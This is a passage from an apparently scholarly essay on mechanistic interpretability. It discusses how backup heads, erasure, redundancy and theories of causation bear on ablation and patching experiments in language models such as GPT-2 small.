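Even so, the experiments show preemption of only part of the score, not of the answer. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze the backups, the logit difference was still 1.72, so "Mary" still had the higher logit on average. They did not freeze the negative heads, which provide much of the repair, and doing so might have lowered the score further.

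Name mover heads 9.6 and 9.9 run in parallel, so neither can preempt the other. If either alone would have been enough for the model to answer "Mary", they overdetermine the answer and jointly preempt the backup heads. Nobody has tested whether either is enough with the later heads frozen.

The eight backup heads do not all fit one role. Wang and colleagues removed several of them one after another from the isolated circuit, after taking out the name movers. The logit difference was 2.11 at the start and 0.81 after six removals:

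| Head removed | Logit difference before | Logit difference after |
|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | 2.11 | 1.88 |
| 10.6 | 1.88 | 1.65 |
| 10.2 | 1.65 | 1.49 |
| 10.1 | 1.49 | 1.37 |
| 11.2 | 1.37 | 0.95 |
| 9.7 | 0.95 | 0.81 |

We would expect these falls from backups, but they do not prove that the heads were inactive before. Heads 9.0 and 9.7 cannot respond to the loss of the name movers, so they are better classed as minor producers that were already active in the intact model. Heads 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 already behaved like weak name movers on the intact run, which makes them part producer and part backup. Head 11.2 favoured "John" in the intact model, yet removing it here causes the largest fall. Its effect seems to have reversed, although the order of removal may affect the size of each fall.

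A yes-or-no definition of causation can exaggerate the importance of such mixed roles. Under Lee and Bareinboim's definition, head B in the worked example is a cause of the answer because the answer survives the loss of either A or B but fails when both are removed, and removing B changes what B writes from 0.2 to 0. If B had written exactly 0 on the intact run, it would not be a cause. A contribution of 0.2 to a score of 3.4 is hardly enough to decide whether B is a cause, so reporting the numbers is more useful for mixed roles.

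### Heads that do not carry the answer

The answer "Mary" depends on the four S-inhibition heads, even though their output contains nothing that names Mary. To compare the two signals it does contain, the repeated name and its position, Wang and colleagues replaced each one separately:

| Signal for the repeated name | Position signal intact | Position signal reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 3.55 | −0.99 |
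| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The scores are logit differences, so negative values mean that the model favours "John". The effects of the two signals roughly add up. P is 1 if the position signal is intact and −1 if it is reversed. T is defined the same way for the name signal, except that it is 0 for an unrelated name. The score is then close to 2.31P + 0.99T, with an average error of 7% of the normal score, so the position matters more than the name.

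Double prevention fits the S-inhibition heads best. Like the escort pilot, they stop something that would have interfered with the outcome, in this case the copying of "John". The fit is imperfect because a name mover's attention weights have to add up to one, so taking weight away from "John" gives more to "Mary". The S-inhibition heads thus both remove a threat and strengthen the producer, whereas Billy's shot only removed a threat to Suzy's bomber.

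The S-inhibition heads could also be called a switch. The model names someone from the sentence whether their signals are intact or reversed, so the heads merely select the name, and only the outcome "Mary" rather than "John" depends on them. Removing the heads is less informative than reversing their signals, because without all four the isolated circuit has almost no preference between the names (a logit difference of 0.24).

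The position signal comes from the earlier heads that detect the repetition. Wang and colleagues found that giving these heads the wrong position lowered the score at least 88% as much as changing the S-inhibition heads directly. Giving the earlier heads a different repeated name in the same position had less than 8% of that effect.

Two groups of these heads, the duplicate token heads and the induction heads, find the earlier "John" in different ways. They supply the same kind of information, but neither group can replace the other in the isolated circuit. The circuit normally scores about 3.1, and its score falls to 0.60 without the three duplicate token heads and to 0.97 without the four induction heads. Chen and colleagues report that OR gates in this task almost always join connections with the same function, while AND gates tend to join different functions. A shared function is therefore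 a reason to test for redundancy, but the removal results show that it cannot establish redundancy alone.

The two negative name movers have no row in the table because they are erasers with respect to "Mary", but they look like a primary and a backup with respect to each other. If head 10.7 does not suppress a repeated word, that word is still a strong candidate when head 11.10 runs, and 11.10 suppresses it instead. McDougall and colleagues found that up to half of 10.7's indirect effect on the model's prediction error runs through 11.10. The same head can therefore be an eraser of one effect and the preempting producer of another.

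### MLP layers and neurons

The late MLP layers that McGrath and colleagues studied are also erasers, because they subtract less when an earlier attention layer is missing. A negative contribution alone would not show erasure. Rushing and Nanda point out that a third component could cause both a positive contribution and a later negative one. Removing the component that makes the positive contribution would then leave the negative contribution unchanged, so it would be wrong to call it erasure.

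Attention layer 20 in the same model acts as a backup for layer 18, at least in McGrath and colleagues' example. They leave open whether it restores only the lost logit or also supplies information that other layers would have taken from layer 18.

The first MLP layer of GPT-2 small is harder to classify. On the indirect object task, removing this layer alone makes the model give the wrong name a higher probability than the right one. McDougall and colleagues treat the layer's output as the effective representation of each token, which later heads take as input. This suggests that the layer is an early producer, since a head can copy "Mary" only if something has represented "Mary" in a form the head can use. The layer might instead provide general conditions that every head needs. Replacing its output at the position of "Mary" with its output for another name would help to decide between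 these possibilities. If the layer is a producer, the name movers should then copy the other name.

The clearest case of constant background support is the group of 12 neurons that Yavuz found in Qwen3-0.6B. Setting their activations to zero lowered the margin, but replacing them with values from other capital questions did not. A typical neuron in the group had an activation of about 2.5, only about 0.12 away from its average on other questions.

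These neurons probably help through later components or the final normalisation, perhaps by enabling the model to answer in this format at all. They cannot be helping mainly by promoting the right answer directly. The answers were the letters A and B, so a constant vector would push towards the same letter every time, helping when that letter was right and doing harm when it was wrong. Yet one neuron had the largest effect on all ten questions, both before and after Yavuz swapped the two options. If the neurons do work indirectly, zeroing them with everything later frozen, including the normalisation, should have little average effect on the margin. Yavuz did not run this test.

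Whether to call such neurons causes depends partly on what one wants to explain. They are causes in Hall's broad sense of the word. But someone who wants to know why the model answered "Paris" instead of "Stockholm" will leave them out, because they were just as active when the model gave other answers.

Yavuz's neurons for two-step questions behave more like producers. Inserting their activations from the simpler question lowered the logit of the right answer, such as "Scar", by a median of 3.7, and raised the logit of the intermediate name, such as "Simba", by 4.1. So the answer tends to follow the inserted activations. The effects of neurons within a group mostly add up, and only 22 of 2,112 pairs showed a clear interaction, so some neurons were unlikely to be idle backups for others in the same group.

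### Roles that change between prompts

A component's causal role is specific to a particular run. Rushing and Nanda observed the backup name movers moving names on more general text with no head removed, so these heads are ordinary producers on those texts. Head 10.7 makes the model less likely to say "Mary" when that is the right answer, but more likely to say "war" after "All's fair in love and". The induction heads supply a position in the indirect object task but directly promote the next token on repeated text.

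The labels also depend on one's theory of causation. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, notes that the exact meaning of both terms often remains unclear. He defines them using structural equations but lets the user supply the theory of causation. Two researchers could therefore agree on every number in the worked example and still disagree about whether B is a cause.

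Most published measurements are averages over many texts, which makes it hard to see whether a head's role changes from one text to another. If head B contributes 0.2 on average, it might add 0.2 to every answer. Or it might add 2.0 to one answer in ten and nothing to the others, making it a full producer on some texts and an inactive backup on the rest. The same uncertainty applies to the average contribution that Gong and colleagues measured for the backup heads on the intact run. We would need each head's contribution to each sentence to tell whether these heads all contribute every time or different heads contribute on different sentences.

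## Whether production is more than a finer test of dependence

Several of the tests that separate a preempting head from its backup use runs that never took place, such as one in which the first head is missing and the backup stays frozen. In a network, production might therefore be just dependence measured under the right conditions. Mueller takes a similar position, arguing that counterfactual theories, which define causes by dependence, are good enough for interpretability if researchers allow for two faults.

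One fault is that searches which test components one at a time systematically miss redundant causes. Mueller argues that these misses could matter even in a large search, because networks may encode some kinds of behaviour more redundantly than others, and the search would then miss particular mechanisms rather than a random few. Effects in a network come in degrees, so a redundant component may still show a small effect when tested alone, but researchers usually keep only the components whose effect exceeds some threshold.

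### The hiker and the boulder

The other fault is that dependence doesn't always pass along a chain. In an example Mueller takes from Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker would not have ducked without the boulder, and would not have survived without ducking. But the survival doesn't depend on the boulder, since the hiker would have lived if the boulder had never moved.

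Halpern worked out conditions under which dependence passes from A through B to C. In one set of conditions, one value of A leads to B having the value b₁, which leads to the outcome c₁. A second value of A leads to b₂, and that value of A and b₂ together lead to a different outcome, c₂. The hiker case fails this test because the hiker survives either way. Another set requires that A can bring about every value of B and that every path from A to C runs through B. The case fails this test too, because the boulder threatens the hiker directly as well as prompting the ducking.

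Mueller expects most chains in neural networks to fail both tests. Many neurons influence B, so A alone seldom determines it, and the number of paths around B grows exponentially with the number of layers between A and C. A whole residual stream could serve as a bottleneck, but it is too coarse to interpret.

This argument is weaker for a single run, where every other input to B already has a value, so changing A usually does change B. The second set of conditions is also sufficient but not necessary, so dependence can pass along a chain that doesn't meet it. In networks, dependence most clearly fails to pass along a chain in cases of erasure, which have the same structure as the boulder example. The score depends on the eraser's output, and that output depends on the earlier head, but removing the head does not change the score.

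### Where a succession feature came from

Mueller illustrates the practical drawback with Pythia 70M, a small language model that predicts "4" after a list numbered 1 to 3. Marks and colleagues (2024) had traced this prediction using sparse autoencoders, which are similar to transcoders and describe a component's output as a combination of features. They found one mechanism that promotes the next item in a sequence and another that copies earlier parts of the list. The sequence mechanism began at a feature in the layer-3 attention output that had no incoming connections in their graph.

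Mueller then ran the same method with that feature's activation as the outcome, instead of the model's prediction. The new graph showed where the feature came from. Features in layer 0 respond to specific numbers, those in layer 1 to sequences of numbers in any order, and those in layer 2 to increasing sequences. A parallel chain starts with commas in general and narrows to commas in lists of numbers.

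A search tied to the final prediction had missed the earlier features, but the study doesn't show why. Something later may have cancelled their effects, as with the boulder, or the effects may have been too small to pass the threshold. Mueller also labelled the features by hand and, because ablating almost 600,000 of them one by one was impractical, estimated their effects from gradients.

Mueller recommends that researchers who want to know how a model will behave on new inputs keep some of these local dependences, even where the component barely affects the output. Keeping them all would make the graph unreadable. The new graph also contained features for numbered citations in square brackets, which probably reflect the texts Mueller used more than how the model counts. Mueller would prioritize whatever most shortens the description of the mechanism, and would use varied texts to filter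 out features that matter only for a few inputs.

### Removing sets and injecting signals

One remedy for redundant causes is to remove components in sets. Since no one can test every set, Mueller suggests a greedy search, which builds up a set one component at a time.

The size of the joint effect helps show what kind of redundancy is present. In the previous section's worked example, removing heads A and B separately had effects of 0.8 and 0.2, but removing both had an effect of 2.7 because B could no longer make up for A. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) found the opposite in Geneformer, a model of gene activity. Removing two features from the same biological pathway together had only 74% of the summed effect of removing them separately, and removing three had 59%. The study calls this redundancy, but if the features could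 replace one another, the joint effect should be larger than the sum. A joint effect below the sum suggests that the separate removals do much of the same damage.

*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports a case that looks more like substitution. Removing a single readable unit changed the model's next-token predictions by less than 0.001 nats, a negligible amount, while removing units in blocks did more damage than their separate effects would predict. The paper recommends removing a feature's direction from the activations instead. Because this removes the feature from every unit that carries it, it is a good test of whether the output depends on the feature, but it can't show which unit supplied the feature on a given run.

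Mueller's other remedy is to inject signals as well as remove them. It builds on *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), which proposes both removing signals on a normal run and restoring them on an altered one. The searches by Chen and colleagues showed that restoring signals can reveal interchangeable inputs that removal misses.

Restoring a component's normal output won't reveal an idle backup, though, because an idle backup's normal output is close to nothing. Mueller's version instead injects a high activation into an inactive component. This could reveal the backup, but it would also pick out any head that can write "Mary", including heads that never do so on this kind of sentence. Injection therefore measures what a component can produce, which may be quite different from what it did produce.

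### Does a single ablation find the preempting component?

Mueller writes that in preemption, ablating one component at a time would reveal the component that did the work, and that only the backup would stay hidden until the first had gone. This is true only if the backup is a poor substitute. Suppose a head contributes c to the score and later components restore a fraction r of the loss. Ablating it then lowers the score by

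(1 − r) × c

and the search finds the head only if this exceeds the threshold. With a contribution of 3 and a threshold of 0.5, the head stays visible at 70% repair, where the drop is 0.9. At 90% repair the drop is 0.3, and the search discards the component that supplied most of the answer.

GPT-2 small's name movers come close to this, since removing all three together barely lowered the score. Wang and colleagues found them by path patching, so the best-known case of preemption in a language model did not come from single ablations.

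Mueller's procedure for finding backups also fails when repair is complete. The experimenter ablates the components already found and looks for new ones that now matter, so the first component must be found some other way. The experimenter instead has to remove the component and its backup together, or freeze the later components.

### The case for reducing production to dependence

Freezing the later components suggests that production might be a finer-grained form of dependence. A head's direct effect is already a counterfactual quantity, even though it can match the head's contribution to the actual run. In preemption, the effect depends on the cause once we hold the backup fixed, even though the case seemed to show production without dependence. Production along a longer route could be a series of such dependences.

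Philosophers' examples give some support to the view that production is only a finer test of dependence. *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) defines causes by a counterfactual rule with an extra clause. When we suppose that a neuron had not fired, we must still treat any backup it blocked as blocked. With this clause, the rule picks out the intuitive causes in a series of standard diagrams, including cases of preemption.

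An experimenter can also freeze any head in a network and compute the result, whereas no one can rerun Suzy's throw with Billy's rock held in mid-air. This is Mueller's main reason to stay with counterfactual theories. Researchers have complete access to the network's values and connections, and the rival theories are harder to apply. Regularity theories struggle to tell causes from mere correlates. Another theory counts something as a cause if including it allows a shorter description of the effect, and Mueller objects that such a variable may describe the effect without executing it. The objection is reasonable, but executing an effect sounds very much like producing it.

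Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) seem to contradict the claim that counterfactuals are easy to obtain. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, they arrange evidence on Judea Pearl's ladder, whose rungs are, from lowest to highest, association, the effect of an intervention, and what would have happened in one particular case if something had been different. They call claims on the highest rung "largely unverifiable without controlled supervision", partly because they require the researcher to state which variables stay fixed.

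Aaron Mueller is an author of both papers, and the two views are easier to reconcile than they look. For a question about a particular head on a particular prompt, the network is its own causal model. The weights and prompt are fixed and the computation is deterministic, so once experimenters have decided what to freeze, they can find the answer by rerunning the network. Answers about a concept such as honesty are much more uncertain, because someone first has to show that a given activation pattern represents honesty.

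### Choosing what to hold fixed

The choice of what to freeze is also the weak point of the reduction. In the previous section's worked example, removing head A causes a drop of 0.8 if everything later can respond, 1.3 if only the MLP is frozen, 2.5 if only the backup is frozen, and 3.0 if both are. Each is the correct answer to a different counterfactual question. GPT-2 small has 24 heads after layer 9, so for a name mover in that layer there are almost 17 million ways to choose which later heads to freeze, even leaving out the MLPs.

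The figure of 2.5 is the best measure of what A contributed to the score on the actual run. It includes the extra loss that A caused by triggering the MLP and excludes the backup's takeover, which never happened. But we picked this figure because we already knew which response occurred on the actual run. If that knowledge is knowledge of production, reducing production to dependence in this way is circular.

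Someone who favours the reduction could try to replace this choice with a fixed rule. Freezing everything requires no judgement, but it assigns no effect to a head that works only through later heads. Halpern's definition allows any set of variables to be frozen at their actual values, but it still counts a railway switch and a fully erased contribution as causes. The rule for neuron diagrams selects the shortest path from cause to effect. Every head at the last position of a transformer has a one-step path to the output, so this rule would select the direct path even for a head that worked mainly through others.

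The most promising rule tests each connection separately. We hold the receiving component's other inputs at their actual values and check whether its output depends on the input from that connection. Anything linked to the effect by a chain of such dependences counts as a cause. This rule requires no prior knowledge of the route, but it again makes the boulder a cause of the hiker's survival. The hiker's ducking depended on the boulder, and with the boulder still rolling, survival depended on the ducking.

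Hall avoids this result because ducking only prevented a collision and didn't produce the survival. To reach the same verdict, a defender of the reduction has to separate the links that carried something from those that prevented something. In a network, this means checking what the intermediate component wrote. If a head wrote zero because an earlier head had silenced it, the link through it carried nothing.

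The circularity is therefore less serious than it first appears. We can read from the record, without a theory of production, that the backup wrote 0.2 on the intact run and 1.9 after the ablation. We do need a baseline before we can call 0.2 "hardly active". Production in a network seems to involve no facts beyond the equations, the actual activations and a baseline. But it differs from any single test of dependence, because we use the activations to select which of the many true counterfactuals describe the route that operated.

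Tests of dependence on whole components can also fail to identify the route by which those components produce a behaviour. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a forum post about a toy network, gives each candidate subcircuit four scores. Two measure whether the subcircuit's normal activity restores the behaviour on an altered run and whether disturbing the subcircuit destroys the behaviour on a normal one. The other two apply the same tests to the rest of the network. Several subcircuits scored perfectly on the first pair, and only the second pair singled out one set of neurons. Subcircuits that connected those neurons in different ways still received identical scores.

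### Is anything conserved?

A theory of production that didn't rely on counterfactuals would avoid the problem of what to freeze. Wesley Salmon proposed that one thing influences another by transferring a conserved quantity to it, as a billiard ball transfers momentum to the ball it hits. Mueller finds the idea appealing and asks what the quantity could be in a transformer. Some other networks carry a state vector from one token to the next, and an analysis could track which components write to or erase from that vector.

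In a transformer, the obvious candidate for production is a component's contribution to the residual stream. This criterion correctly distinguishes a primary head, which wrote the name, from an idle backup, which wrote almost nothing. It would also set apart the S-inhibition heads, which change where the name movers attend without passing on the name "Mary".

But these contributions are not conserved. Suppose the stream at "Mary" holds a vector of size 5 that identifies the name, and three name movers each give this position a weight of 0.6 and copy the vector unchanged. Together they add 9 to the stream at the last position, and the original 5 stays where it was. Unlike a billiard ball, which loses the momentum it passes on, a head copies a signal without using it up. The weights within one head sum to one, but this limits where the head reads from, not how much several heads can write.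 MLP neurons are even further from conserving anything, since a small change in input can switch a neuron from writing nothing to writing a large vector.

Erasure is a deeper difficulty for transfer theories. Suppose two heads each add 3 towards "Mary" and a later MLP subtracts 3. The stream then contains a net 3, with no record of which head's contribution the MLP cancelled. We could remove each head in turn and see when the MLP subtracts less. This might settle the question, but it is a test of dependence. If we need such a test to track the quantity being transferred, the transfer theory doesn't give an independent account of production.

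The final normalisation adds a complication because it changes the size of every contribution in logits. Rushing and Nanda describe it as a "passive" part of the model, and no component passes anything to another when the normalisation rescales the stream. Rescaling leaves each component's share of the total unchanged, but these shares don't behave like portions of a substance that moved from one place to another. In the example with two heads and an MLP, each head would have a share of 100% and the MLP a share of −100%. The shares sum to 100%, as the shares of any total must. Contributions are better understood as a breakdown of the total for one run.

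### Matching the evidence to the purpose

If both relations can be worked out from the same equations and activations, the choice between them depends largely on what someone wants to know. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about how to divide a network into parts. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without treating one level as the true one, and different divisions of a network may suit different aims, such as controlling its outputs or detecting deception. Researchers can choose whether to describe heads or features, but once they have chosen heads and a baseline, the run determines which heads wrote the name.

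Published claims often go beyond the evidence for them. Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 185 claims from interpretability papers with the methods behind them. They judged that 53.5% could be read as stronger than the method supports, typically because an intervention had changed the behaviour and the paper then referred to "the circuit", as if there were only one. The figure is rough, because a language model made the main ratings under human oversight, and when seven models repeated the task, their figures ranged from 34% to 66%. The scheme is also inconsistent, since the instructions for raters treat "encodes" as a counterfactual claim and the checklist for authors treats it as only an association. Joshi and colleagues stress that the result concerns wording and doesn't show that the findings are wrong.

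In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish a component's causal relevance, which an ablation can show, from its causal role. To establish a role, researchers should say what operation they think the component performs and predict which later quantities will change and which will not.

The most useful evidence for explaining one output is what each component contributed on that prompt, together with tests that freeze any response that didn't occur on the actual run. The explanation should include what was frozen, and it applies only to that prompt. Joshi and colleagues point out that if a change in activation would have made a model refuse one harmful request, we can't assume it would make the model refuse others.

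Someone who plans to edit a model needs the total effect instead, since the edited model's later layers can respond to the change. The experiment should use the planned change, because zeroing a neuron and replacing its value can have very different results. It should also examine the text the model writes. In one of Yavuz's tests, the right answer was "England" and the intermediate answer was "Liverpool". After the intervention, Qwen3-1.7B wrote "Liverpool, England", so the first word had changed but the output still contained the right answer.

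The components that produced an answer may not be the best ones to edit. Mueller cites Hase and colleagues (2023), who found that the components that matter most in causal tests are not the most effective places to change a stored fact. The kind of edit also matters. According to Joshi and colleagues, steering a model towards a concept may require identifying only the group of directions that carries it, while editing a piece of knowledge requires telling the individual elements apart.

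Redundancy can even make an edit safer. Chen and colleagues imagine a connection that the network uses for one task but that must be removed for it to perform another. If the network can also do the first task without that connection, an engineer could remove it and preserve both abilities.

Permanent changes may also have different effects from temporary ones. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on zebra finches in which briefly silencing a brain region disrupted singing at once, but birds with permanent damage to the region recovered their song. A language model with fixed weights can't recover over time, but one that receives further training after an edit might.

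Finding every component that could produce a behaviour matters most to someone who wants to remove the behaviour altogether. Chen and colleagues show that this is a different task from finding a circuit that reproduces the behaviour. Such a circuit needs every connection in a group whose inputs are jointly necessary, but only one from a group in which any input would suffice. To remove the behaviour, the experimenter must cut every connection in the second kind of group, but only one in each group of the first kind. Connections whose effects add up must be included to reproduce the behaviour and cut to remove it.

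Chen and colleagues searched for circuits in GPT-2 small by both removing and restoring signals. The circuits they found reproduced the model's behaviour about as well as circuits found by removal alone. Cutting out the circuits from the combined search did more damage on all three tasks.

Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice that shows the limits of such a search. While a mouse waits to make a movement, neural activity on both sides of a motor area predicts the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, the activity there soon recovered, but when they silenced both, it did not recover before the wait was over. Either side can therefore maintain the plan and help restore the other. The experiment shows that silencing both sides erases the plan, but not how much each side contributes when neither is silenced.
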